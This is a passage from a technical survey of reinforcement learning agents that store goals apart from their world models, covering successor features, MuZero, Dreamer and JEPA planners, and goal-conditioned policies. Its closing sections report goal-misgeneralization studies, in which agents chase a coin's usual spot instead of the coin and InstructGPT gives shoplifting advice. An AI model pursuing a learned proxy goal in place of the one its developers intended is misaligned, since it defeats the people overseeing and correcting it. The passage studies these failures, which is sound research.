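ψᵢ = φᵢ + γλᵢφᵢ + γ²λᵢ²φᵢ + … = θᵢφᵢ, where θᵢ = 1 / (1 − γλᵢ).

For example, if γ = 0.9, λᵢ = 0.5 and the feature is 2 now, its expected value is 1 after one step and 0.5 after two. The discounted sum is 2 / (1 − 0.45), or about 3.64. The agent can calculate this without a network for ψ, and its values become

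Q = w₁θ₁φ₁ + w₂θ₂φ₂ + … .

When the goal moves, only w has to change. The formula is exact for the random walk only if the features have this property exactly. In practice, the researchers used a slightly altered walk that can also follow transitions backwards, and kept only 128 features.

The test environment was a grid with 84 free cells and four moves, where reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. The goal stayed in one place for 250,000 steps and in another for the next 250,000, and then the sequence repeated. Over five seeds, both versions of the spectral agent kept nearly the maximum return through every change. SimpleSF and DQN learned the first goal but lost most of their return each time the goal moved.

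These results support the idea that an agent can adapt quickly if only w has to change. But they don't show that spectral successor features are a better learning method, because the agents started with very different information.

| Agent | What it observed | What it learned during the test |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | An image of the grid | All its weights |
| SimpleSF | An image of the grid | φ, ψ and w |
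| Spectral, offline | An image, processed by a network already trained on every cell | w |
| Spectral, online | The number of its current cell | A map of the transitions, and w |

The offline agent's features came from a million random steps taken before the test. The online agent had to explore, but didn't have to work out its position from an image. Both agents updated w after every step with a learning rate of 0.003, while SimpleSF updated it every 16 steps with a rate of 0.00001. These different settings may account for some of the difference in results. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that the agents had unequal information and describe the comparison as a bound, not a direct contest.

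The online agent's features were also subject to a simple form of drift. The agent rebuilt them every 1,000 steps as its map improved, carrying w over unchanged each time. The calculation that produces the features can reverse the sign of any feature. If a feature at the goal changed from 0.3 to −0.3 and its weight stayed at 2, its contribution to the reward would change from 0.6 to −0.6. The researchers therefore matched the signs to those of the previous features after every rebuild. The agent kept its high return, but it also kept learning w from new rewards, so the experiment doesn't show whether matching the signs would have been enough with w frozen.

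### Rewards that trap the spectral agent

If the values are exact, moves are predictable and there is a single positive reward, the spectral agent always reaches its goal from any state where the random walk could reach the goal. Each step leads either to the goal or to a state whose value is at least 1/γ times that of the current state. Values can't grow forever, so the agent must eventually reach the goal.

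This guarantee fails when there are both positive and negative rewards. The researchers describe a mouse that must pass through a narrow corridor with lava on both sides to reach some cheese. A mouse that moved randomly would probably fall into the lava, so the corridor has a negative value under the reference policy.

A version with only two cells shows how this traps the agent. The mouse starts in a cell where three of its four moves run into walls and the fourth leads to the corridor. From the corridor, one move reaches the cheese for +1, two reach the lava for −1, and one leads back. With γ = 0.9, under a random walk, entering the corridor is worth about −0.27 and bumping into a wall about −0.18, so the mouse keeps bumping into the wall, although two correct moves would give it a return of 0.9.

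Like the one-step agent in the maze with three exits, the mouse doesn't take into account that it would choose well once it reached the corridor. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues removed the lava from their test grid for this reason, but most practical tasks include both things to reach and things to avoid.

### A fixed map with changing goals

*ATLAS* (Lawlor and Brown, 2026) kept the agent's reference points fixed instead of its reference policy. The agent builds a map of places it has visited, and in the main navigation task, each place stays fixed on the map once added. Successor features calculated on this map help the agent choose a destination, and a separate controller learns how to move from one place to the next.

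In a simulated maze, the goal moved a third of the way through the million training steps and later returned to its original position. Across five seeds, ATLAS adapted within a few thousand steps and still remembered the route to the original goal. But it performed worse and less steadily there than before, because the controller had partly forgotten the necessary movements. So an agent can keep its goal and its map but get worse at acting on them.

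The undivided agents never learned to reach even the first goal in this maze, so comparing them with ATLAS is uninformative. ATLAS also restarted its random exploration each time the task changed, so it had a signal of the change.

In another test, Lawlor and Brown let the places on the map shift during learning. Some places moved into walls, and the agent often failed to reach the goal even before the goal had moved. This suggests that drift in the predictive component can seriously impair the agent's performance. However, the altered version also deleted old connections and ignored the direction of travel between places, so drift may not have caused all of the failures.

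### When return recovers but choices don't

Most of these experiments measure return after a change, but an agent can recover its return without recovering its earlier choices. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) show this with an undivided agent in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*. They trained the agent, SpireZero, to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2* and followed it through real updates to the game.

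One update weakened a card called Forgotten Ritual, which had given the player energy whenever it was played, by making it work only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. The agent playing one of the game's characters had taken this card in three out of four opportunities, and the update lowered its win rate by 10 percentage points. The agent recovered within three to five hours of training, mainly by abandoning the card. When the researchers returned it to the old version of the game, it won as often as an agent trained only on that version.

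The agent still chose differently after the researchers restored the card's original rule. They offered it the card 156 times, and it refused every time. Its interest in the card had halved within about 35 million decisions, but it needed 400 to 500 million to regain about half of its former interest. The reward for winning never changed, but because the agent had stopped trying the card, it had no reason to reconsider it.

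This difference was not visible in the win rate, and someone who saw only the refusals might have inferred that the agent had come to dislike the card. A separated agent with a fixed reward function could get stuck in the same way, like the maze agent that kept turning right.

### The missing experiment with frozen weights

Return is an even weaker measure of whether a goal has stayed fixed. The agents in the successor-feature experiments keep receiving rewards and are supposed to follow the current reward, so a high return shows that they have done so. To test whether an agent can keep a goal, researchers would need to freeze the reward weights w, let the features keep learning, and check whether the agent still prefers the same things. No published study appears to have done this.

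*Same State, Different Task* (Kessler, Parker-Holder and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest evidence. Its agent shares features across tasks but has a separate output layer for each. While the agent trains on one maze, the output layers for the others stay fixed but the shared features change. A penalty limits changes to the features that mattered in earlier tasks. Removing this penalty lowered the median score over ten seeds from 0.85 to 0.45 on one set of five mazes and from 0.60 to 0.40 on another, even when the researchers told the agent which maze it was in.

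Feature drift is a likely cause of this drop. But the output layers held Q-values rather than reward weights, and they had a chance to readjust because the agent returned to each maze three times. The lower scores also don't show whether the agent had begun to pursue something else or had become less competent.

Replacing the features altogether does more damage. *R3L* (2024) found that networks trained from different seeds describe the same images so differently that one network's controller can't use another's features. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* (2025) tested controllers with unfamiliar features on a simulated lunar lander. One pairing scored an average of −413, and 19 after a mathematical translation between the unfamiliar features and those the controller was trained with. These experiments confirm that fixed weights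 depend on the features they were trained with, but gradual drift within one network may do much less damage.

A direct test could use an agent that values a coin at 1 and a key at 0.5, with each episode ending when it picks up either. Once the agent chose reliably, the researchers would freeze w and let φ and ψ keep learning in rooms with new lighting, layouts and floors. From time to time they would pause all learning and offer the agent a coin and a key at different distances. With γ = 0.9, it should walk up to six extra steps for the coin, since the coin's discounted value falls from about 0.53 at six extra steps to about 0.48 at seven, below the key's 0.5. If it later went only two extra steps, its preference for the coin would have weakened, even if it still chose the coin whenever both were equally close.

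SimpleSF would need changes before researchers could test it this way. As long as L_ψ included the observed reward, the agent would keep learning its goal from the environment, whatever happened to w. Researchers could replace that reward with the agent's own estimate, φ·w, but constant features would then satisfy the equations again, so φ would need another source of training. One option is to train φ to predict the next state, as Jajoo and colleagues did.

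The researchers should also record φ·w for the coin and the key. If those numbers changed, the frozen weights would no longer mean the same thing. If they stayed the same but the agent's choices changed, errors in ψ would probably be the cause, and more practice might correct them.

Three comparisons would help interpret the results. One agent could have both φ and w frozen, and another could refit w to a fixed set of labelled images after each update. The third could be an undivided agent that keeps learning from rewards computed by a frozen copy of the original φ and w. The last comparison would show whether storing the goal separately protects it better than repeatedly teaching the same goal to an undivided agent.

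The test would also need agents that kept training in the original rooms, because some choices change even when the environment doesn't. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) found that when DQN trained on Atari games, a single update typically changed the preferred action in about 10 percent of states. An agent that picked the key once and returned to the coin after the next update would probably be showing this churn. If the distance it would walk for the coin fell steadily over thousands of updates and across many seeds, that would be much better evidence that its goal was changing.

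## Measurements of planners with learned models

A planner with a one-step dynamics model should avoid the outdated predictions of successor features. But a network that learns from camera images has to keep some details of a scene and drop others. If rewards influence which details the network learns to keep, the dynamics model still depends on the objective.

The main designs differ in how much reward enters that training.

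| Design | Errors that train the dynamics model | How the agent chooses actions |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Predicted rewards, values and actions | Search guided by a learned policy and value function |
| Dreamer-type agents | Predicted observations and rewards | Usually a policy trained on imagined experience |
| Joint-embedding planners | Predicted features | Search for a plan that ends near an encoded goal |

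### MuZero and value equivalence

DeepMind's MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi using a model it had learned. One network turns the present situation into a list of numbers, called the latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action and returns the next latent state and a reward. A third estimates the value of a latent state and the best action there. During training, the algorithm runs the model through the actions the agent took and corrects the model's errors in reward, value and policy. Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Consistent Models and Values* that this training never compares the predicted latent state with the one the agent later computes from its observations.

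The theory behind such models is the principle of value equivalence, which Grimm (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A model is value equivalent to the environment, for a policy π and a function v, if

E_model[r + γv(s′)] = E_environment[r + γv(s′)],

where both sides average over the actions π takes and the states that follow. The model then gives the same one-step value update as the real world, though it may be wrong about everything else. Grimm argues that this makes good use of a network with limited capacity. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise counts it as an advantage that such a model can leave out whatever is unrelated to the task.

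Suppose a corridor leads to a red room, and the agent values the red room and a blue room at 5 each. A model in which the corridor leads to the blue room is value equivalent, because the mistake doesn't change any value. If developers then make the red room worth 10 and the blue room worth 0, the planner will value the corridor at 0 even though the new reward function is correct, because the model still predicts that the corridor leads to the blue room. A model trained to predict what the agent sees would have had to predict the red room's colour correctly.

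Value equivalence is a stricter requirement when it must hold for more policies and value functions. If it had to hold for a value function that rated red above blue, the model would have to distinguish the red room from the blue one. How safely developers can change MuZero's reward therefore depends partly on how accurate its model is for policies other than the one that produced the training data.

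### How accurate MuZero's model is

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the total reward that agents' learned models predicted for a sequence of actions with the total the real environment gave. The study trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout.

For the agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested (ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, five in Breakout). He and colleagues then tested sequences the agent would rarely choose, including all 256 sequences of eight moves in Cart Pole. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the model predicted its reward. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the better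 policies the same agents learned later.

MuZero plays well despite these errors, partly because its search mostly stays with familiar behaviour. The search simulates one line of play after another, and at each latent state z it follows the action with the highest

Q(z, a) + c π(a|z) √N / (1 + N(a)).

Here Q is the action's estimated value, N counts the simulations that have passed through z, N(a) counts those that tried action a, and c is about 1.25. The policy prior π(a|z) is the probability that the learned policy gives to the action. After 50 simulations, an untried action gets a bonus of about 6.2 if its prior is 0.7, but only 0.09 if its prior is 0.01, in which case the search may never try it.

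He et al. removed the policy prior's guidance by giving every action the same prior. They also replaced the value function with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend more on the model. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than a search that used the real dynamics. With the policy prior restored, planning did somewhat better than the learned policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. Measurements in Cart Pole confirmed that the prior led the search to plans whose rewards the model predicted more accurately.

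These experiments don't show that training on rewards caused the errors. Reward also affects the data, because the agent collects its experience while pursuing a particular goal, and most networks predict poorly for behaviour they have rarely seen. He et al. suggest that a model trained to predict observations might generalise better from limited data, but they did not test one.

### Giving MuZero a new reward

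He and colleagues also kept the reward the same throughout, but their results suggest that changing it could make planning less reliable. A new reward often calls for behaviour that the old policy rarely tried, and the model predicts the results of such behaviour least accurately. If developers replaced only the reward predictor, the policy prior would still steer the search towards the old behaviour, and the value function would still score the end of each plan by the old reward.

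van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, measured how quickly MuZero adapts. Their test uses an environment with two exits, T1 and T2, which initially pay 4 and 2. After the agent has learned this, T1's reward drops to 1, and for a while the agent experiences only the area around T1. An ideal planner would need no further training to head for T2 from the middle of the environment. The researchers express any delay as regret, the equivalent number of training steps during which the agent fails completely.

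In a version of Mountain Car, where a weak engine has to rock a car up a hill, MuZero's regret was 2,240 steps with the best settings and up to 6,120 with others. Sarsa, which learns without a model, had a regret of 7,300 steps. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa, but it still had to relearn much of its behaviour after a change that a good planner could have handled at once.

The model may also lack some of the information that a new goal requires. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) trained a separate network to reconstruct game images from MuZero's latent states. In the game Chaser, the present latent state contained the character's exact position, but the latent state predicted five steps ahead did not. When the researchers also trained MuZero to reconstruct images, its predictions kept the position.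 They made this comparison in only two games.

Anand and colleagues also tested MuZero on simulated robot-arm tasks with unfamiliar rewards. After training on ten tasks, it succeeded 97.6 percent of the time on those tasks and 26.5 percent on new ones. After training on 45 tasks, it succeeded 77.2 percent of the time on those tasks and 17.7 percent on new ones. The researchers suspect that value-equivalent models may be poorly suited to new tasks, but the low scores may also reflect that the agent had to work out what the new tasks rewarded. Training the agent to reconstruct images made little difference to these scores, so missing visual detail was probably not the main obstacle.

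### Dreamer-type agents

Dreamer and its predecessor PlaNet learn to predict both observations and rewards. In one experiment, each image consisted of 12,288 numbers and each reward was a single number, so most of what the model had to predict was unrelated to the reward. Such a model should be able to tell a red room from a blue one, even if the color doesn't affect the reward. But the reward function is also a learned network, and it can change when it shouldn't.

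That experiment comes from Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They repeated the test, in which one reward drops from 4 to 1, with PlaNet and DreamerV2 controlling a simulated arm that had two targets. Neither agent adapted, and DreamerV2's reward predictions showed two different reasons for this.

When DreamerV2 kept all its past experience, it kept training on records of the old reward and continued to overestimate the target whose reward had changed. When the researchers deleted those records, it learned the new reward correctly but forgot the rewards everywhere else. The agent's stored objective no longer included the other target's reward, even though that reward had never changed.

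*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) proposes a compromise in which the agent forgets old experience only locally. In a simpler setting, Wan and colleagues used features that let the agent learn about one place without disturbing its predictions about others. Their agent adapted almost perfectly, but a version with neural networks did not.

Developers can avoid both failures by writing the reward function themselves. Van Seijen and colleagues mention PETS, a family of planners that receives the true reward function. They regard this as a limitation because many tasks don't come with a reward function, but it helps anyone who wants the stored objective to stay fixed.

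### When values lag behind rewards

Even a correct reward function affects behaviour only through the component that chooses actions. In Dreamer, that component is the actor, a policy trained on imagined experience. If someone edited the reward function, the actor's behaviour would not change until it had trained on the new rewards.

A planner that searches ahead can have the same problem beyond the end of its search. Suppose an agent stands ten steps from T1 on its left and ten steps from T2 on its right. It has learned that T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 gives a reward of 2. It plans five steps ahead with γ = 0.9 and uses its value function to estimate the rewards after that. Developers reduce T1's reward to 1 in the reward function but don't retrain the value function.

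The value function still rates the position five steps to the left at 4 × 0.9⁴, or 2.62, and the position five steps to the right at 1.31. The agent goes left because its plan ends before reaching the changed reward. Once it is five steps from T1, it can calculate that exiting at T1 is worth only 0.66. But a plan that wastes time and stops two steps short appears to be worth 2.13, because the value function still reflects a reward of 4. The agent therefore stays near T1 and never exits.

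Wan and colleagues observed something similar in a small grid, where they compared two planners with the same kind of one-step model and learned reward function. At each step, one updated the value of a randomly chosen state, and the other updated only the value of its current state. After T1's reward fell, the first planner learned to go to T2. The second, which had updated values only around T1, mostly moved back and forth without collecting any reward. It did worse than Sarsa, which had no model and kept going to T1 for the reduced reward.

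In a similar grid, van Seijen and colleagues measured a regret of about 1,700 steps when the planner updated only the value of its current state, and none when it recalculated all its values at every step. The whole delay therefore came from the lag in the value function.

The grid experiment also showed how a dynamics model can come to depend on an old reward. Replacing the one-step model with one that predicted two steps ahead raised regret from about 1,700 to 24,900, and predicting five steps ahead raised it to 34,800. Like successor features, a prediction several steps ahead assumes that the agent will keep following its old policy.

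When planning adds little to an agent's learned policy, editing the reward function after training may also hardly change what the agent does. A study cited by He and colleagues found that letting MuZero plan at test time added little to its policy network in most environments. Planning did help considerably in the three environments that He and colleagues tested.

### Planning towards an encoded goal

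Most joint-embedding planners have no actor or value function that could lag. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which an encoder turns each camera image into a list of features and a predictor learns from recorded images and actions how those features will change. Training uses no rewards, and the encoder and predictor stay fixed once the agent is in use.

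The user provides an image of the desired result. The planner samples many sequences of actions, uses the predictor to imagine where each one leads, and scores it by

‖ẑ − z_goal‖²,

the squared distance between the predicted final features and the features of the goal image. It then samples new sequences near the best ones and repeats the process. A different goal image takes effect the next time the agent plans, with no retraining. Unlike forward-backward representations, these models don't even need invented rewards.

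The dynamics model depends less on the objective in this design than in the other two, but the objective depends heavily on the encoder. Hu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* that designers write the distance formula by hand after training, and that the formula doesn't reflect which features matter for the task.

For example, suppose one feature records a cup's position and another the brightness of the room. One plan puts the cup exactly where the goal image shows it, but the robot's shadow changes the brightness by 3 units, for a squared error of 9. Another leaves the brightness unchanged and the cup 2 units short, for a squared error of 4. The planner chooses the second plan because its error is smaller, although the user only cared about the cup. A person inspecting the goal image can't tell from it how the planner will weigh these differences.

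The distance is also a poor measure when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the goal is at position −1. One action leads to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and another always leads to −0.5. A predictor that outputs the average places the first action's outcome at 0, a squared distance of 1 from the goal. The second action's squared distance is only 0.25, so the planner picks it even though it never reaches the goal.

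Hu and colleagues replace the distance with the predictor's training error. Their predictor, S-JEPA, learns to restore features from a noisy version, given the actions that led to them. To score a plan, the planner adds noise to the goal's features and measures the predictor's error in restoring them. A small error means the plan is likely to reach the goal. This raised success from 38 to 86 percent in a test with uncertain outcomes, and from 60 to 85 out of 100 trials on a real robot arm.

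However, S-JEPA's planner takes its score directly from the predictor. Retraining the predictor on new dynamics would therefore also change how the planner scores every goal, with no separate formula to hold constant. S-JEPA pursues its goals better partly because it separates the objective from the dynamics less.

If developers let the encoder keep learning, they should store the goal as an image and encode it again after every update. Stored features would become outdated, like the frozen reward weights in the coin and wall example. With re-encoding, the goal would still score zero on the measure the planner minimizes, though the planner might weigh a misplaced cup against a change in brightness differently than before.

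### How search exploits prediction errors

Byrnes warned that a planner tends to select plans that its critic wrongly rates as low-cost. Even without a critic, errors in the dynamics model also lead the planner to favor plans whose cost is underestimated. Suppose 300 plans all have a true cost of 10, and the model's errors in predicting cost are random with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest predicted cost will be about 7.

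*Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction errors in joint-embedding planners. The models in these planners learn from recorded actions, such as a walking robot's coordinated leg movements, but the planner starts by sampling random actions. Prediction errors were several times larger for these first samples than for recorded actions. Across four tasks and three models, the success rate fell from 87 percent for goals 20 steps away to 42 percent for goals 80 steps away.

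The researchers then trained the model on short "skills", codes that a decoder turns into realistic movements, and had the planner search over those. Success at 80 steps rose to 62 percent with the same planner and distance formula. In most cases the model was more accurate than before on the plans the planner considered, though it was no more accurate on the recorded data.

More searching sometimes made planners less successful. In a navigation task with goals 80 steps away, a planner that sampled skills once and took the best reached 94 percent of its goals, while one that repeatedly refined its choice reached 69 percent. Refinement could have led the search towards plans where the model's predictions were wrong, but Couso Coddou and colleagues don't establish the cause.

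Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, note that developers train a model to predict the next state but then use it to choose actions. They generated additional training data to close this gap, and their planner matched or beat a standard search in a tenth of the time. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026), which examines the same mismatch, reports that a model's one-step error on held-out data had almost no correlation with how well the planner performed. Accuracy on the states that the planner could reach was a much better guide to its performance.

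*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) examines a planner that reached 94 percent of goals 25 steps away but only 26 percent of those 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of its model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions planned best over long distances. The paper concludes that the model already contained everything the planner needed, but the planning objective made poor use of it. This is consistent with Skill-JEPA's results, because a planner can fail through either its predictions or its objective.

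To tell whether failures come from the learned model, the cost or the search, researchers can replace the model with the real simulator, as *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) did on sixteen robot tasks. Any failures that remain must come from the cost or the search. Developers of a working robot could instead compare the predicted final features with those the robot reaches, which they couldn't do with an undivided agent. If the two sets of features differ, the predictor was wrong. If they match and are close to the goal's features, but the robot has left a cup in the wrong place, the distance formula or the encoder is at fault.

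But the check comes after the robot has acted, while the safety argument for LeCun's design depends on reviewing a plan before the robot acts. The model's predictions may be least accurate for the plans that a search selects.

### Better planning at the cost of separation

Designers can help a planner by training its features so that the distance between two situations reflects the number of steps needed to get from one to the other. In *Progress-JEPA*, Bai and Xiong (2026) found that the ordinary distance does this only moderately well. In Push-T, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, its rank correlation with the number of steps between two recorded situations was 0.65, where 1 would mean that it put all the pairs in the right order. A measure they trained on the order of events in recordings reached 0.95.

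With everything else held constant, planning succeeded in 69 percent of Push-T trials with the trained cost and 86 percent with the ordinary distance. Most of the additional failures came after the agent had touched the block, when small differences in position matter. Bai and Xiong therefore use the trained cost for navigation and reaching and the ordinary distance for handling objects. In effect, they choose the stored objective by how well the planner performs with it, so its exact form is weak evidence of what anyone wants the agent to do.

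Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, shaped the features more directly. They trained the encoder so that the distance from one situation to another matched a value function that penalizes the agent for every step before it reaches its goal. In some versions, the distance could depend on the direction of travel. The agent had to get through a maze or through a door in a wall, and in the wall task it took either small or large steps.

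| Training of the encoder | Wall, small steps | Wall, large steps | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 55% | 89% | 54% |
| Value | 63% | 94% | 49% |
| Value, with directional distance | 71% | 96% | 63% |
| Value, with directional distance, and prediction | 61% | 85% | 43% |

The directional version did best everywhere, but in the maze it beat prediction by about seven successes in 80 attempts, which could be chance. Training the encoder on both prediction and value made it worse. Even so, Destrade and colleagues expect prediction to produce more general features and to handle random environments better.

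This training puts knowledge of the dynamics into the objective, although it doesn't tie the features to one task, because the value function covers many possible goals. Suppose two spots on opposite sides of a wall are 20 steps apart through a door. Value training would place their features about 20 units apart. A second door cut between them would put them one step apart, but the cost function would still keep them far apart. The planner might avoid the shortcut even after its predictor had learned about the new door, much like the agent with the rewired buttons.

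Liu and colleagues improved planning without using values. Their encoder had to predict features and also retain enough information for one small network to identify the robot's action and another to recover physical measurements such as positions and speeds. Adding the measurements raised success from 83 to 98 percent on Push-T and from 63 to 85 percent on a reaching task, with smaller gains on two other tasks. Such features would remain valid if a new door opened, because they describe where things are and how they move, regardless of the route between them.

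The method requires reliable measurements during training, which are easier to get in a simulator than in a real kitchen. Liu and colleagues use the measuring network only for training, but developers could keep it and apply it to a plan's predicted features to see where the model predicts the block will end up. They would first have to test it on predicted features, because it was trained only on features that the encoder computed from real images.

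## Tests of agents that take their goal as an input

A planner that compares predicted features with a goal image has to search for its actions. A goal-conditioned policy does not search, because it learned during training which action suits each combination of state and goal. Its goal input is easy to check and changes only when someone changes it, so researchers need to test whether the policy's behaviour follows that input. Evidence on this is limited, because most of the well-known experiments on agents that pursue the wrong goal used agents without a goal input.

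### Training with many goals

An ordinary value function Q(s, a) covers one reward. A universal value function Q(s, a, g) also takes the goal g as an input, so one network can learn about many goals at once and reuse what it learns. In principle, the agent picks the action with the highest value for its current goal. Di Ventura and colleagues note that many methods train a separate policy network instead, because finding the highest-valued action is hard when there are infinitely many actions.

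Early in training, a robot told to reach a particular shelf almost never gets there, so it earns almost no reward to learn from. Hindsight relabelling uses these failures. If the robot was told to reach shelf A but ended up at shelf B, the training algorithm changes the recorded goal to B and counts the attempt as a success. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) describes hindsight as using information about to what extent an agent achieved one goal while pursuing another.

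Relabelling is misleading when luck affects the outcome. *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) illustrates this with a gridworld in which the agent must walk around a cliff. Suppose a path along the edge takes two steps but the agent falls half the time, while a safe detour takes five steps. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the edge path is worth 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.41, and the detour is worth 0.59. But relabelling turns each fall into a successful attempt to reach the bottom of the cliff, so falls never lower the edge path's estimated value. An agent trained only on relabelled attempts would value the edge path at 0.81 and take it.

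*ARCHER* (2018) attributes this bias to the unjustified assumption that the agent would have acted the same way if the substituted goal had been its input. *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that relabelling causes no bias when every action has a single possible outcome and the agent can reach every goal from every starting point. Many simulated robot tasks nearly meet these conditions. For other environments, *USHER* (2022) reweights the relabelled attempts to correct the bias, which raised success rates in a range of tests.

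Like the maze agent that missed the best exit, the agent on the cliff has the right goal but chooses badly because its prediction is wrong.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) first demonstrated this experimentally in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They modified several simple video games and trained agents to play them from the screen image, typically on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps.

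In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level full of obstacles and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin in a random position in 2 percent of the training levels made this much less common.

Success rates can hide the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better because it was more skilful at avoiding monsters and lava.

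Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in two other games. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it tried to reach the pictures of keys it already held, displayed in a corner of the screen.

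The CoinRun agent had two parts, a policy that chose its actions and a critic that estimated their value during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest values to places just before the end wall. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases and kept moving right. Someone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have expected it to stop at the wall.

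Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal definition, under which an agent misgeneralizes if it earns a low reward and its behaviour looks more like pursuing some goal than like a fixed set of reactions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that this definition doesn't specify how low the reward must be. The omission matters little for an agent that runs past the coin, but it makes less obvious cases hard to classify.

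These undivided agents received no goal input. The reward for the coin shaped their weights during training, and at test time their only input was the screen image. Their failures therefore can't show that an agent would ignore an explicit description of its goal.

### Which systems had instructions

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to a wider range of systems, including language models. These systems differed in the information available to them.

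| System | Information about the goal at test time | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, maze and key-collecting agents | None | Pursued the coin's usual position, the familiar colour or the keys |
| Apple-collecting agent | None | Kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone |
| Tree-chopping agent | Rewards, from which it was still learning | Cut down nearly all the trees |
| Sphere-visiting agent | Its past rewards, but no description of the task | Followed a misleading partner |
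| Gopher | An instruction and ten examples | Asked unnecessary questions |
| InstructGPT | A user's request | Gave advice on shoplifting |

The apple-collecting agent trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then continued to collect shields instead of apples. An agent trained in episodes of 100 steps behaved almost perfectly, because its training had included time without monsters.

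The tree-chopping agent is especially relevant to agents that keep learning after release. Its reward function was correct and never changed, but trees grew back more slowly when fewer were left. While the agent was still clumsy, chopping faster always increased its reward. It therefore became good at chopping first, then went through a long period of almost no reward before it learned to let the trees recover.

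The sphere-visiting agent had to touch coloured spheres in a particular order, and it trained with a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its negative rewards, but it had not learned during training to stop following a partner when it received them.

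An experiment with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, tests more directly whether a system follows its input. The prompt instructed Gopher to give the value of an expression once it knew all the variables, and included ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknown variables. Gopher handled one or three unknowns, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it responded "What's 6?" before answering. The examples evidently influenced its response more than the instruction did. Current language models would presumably handle this prompt, but the result shows that reading a system's instructions may not be enough to predict its behaviour, even when the instructions are clear.

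The InstructGPT case is more doubtful. The model's detailed advice on stealing from a shop looks like a failure to learn harmlessness, since its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. But they had also told the people who rated its answers to put helpfulness first, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the raters might have preferred the harmful answer. They add that they designed many of their examples to produce misgeneralization, so the examples are little evidence of how common it is.

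In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment in which an input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain the choice. They suggest that subtle features of the environment may act as hidden goal inputs. If so, an inspector would need to know which features the agent responds to, as well as what its official input contains.

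### How rare cases in training affect the goal

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place. Suppose a mouse in a maze should find cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99 percent of the training mazes. If the best possible return in a maze is 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.02 of the best average return could therefore produce this mouse. In general, the researchers proved that a policy that pursues the wrong goal can pass training if

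α ≤ ε,

where α is the share of training levels in which the two goals clearly require different behaviour, and ε is the shortfall that training tolerates. The theorem says that this can happen, not that it will.

The proposed remedy is to train the agent to minimise regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return, in the levels where that gap is largest. A second program searches for these levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the program can move the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learns to follow it. If training comes within ε of the best worst-case result, the agent's average regret is at most ε in any mixture of levels from the same range.

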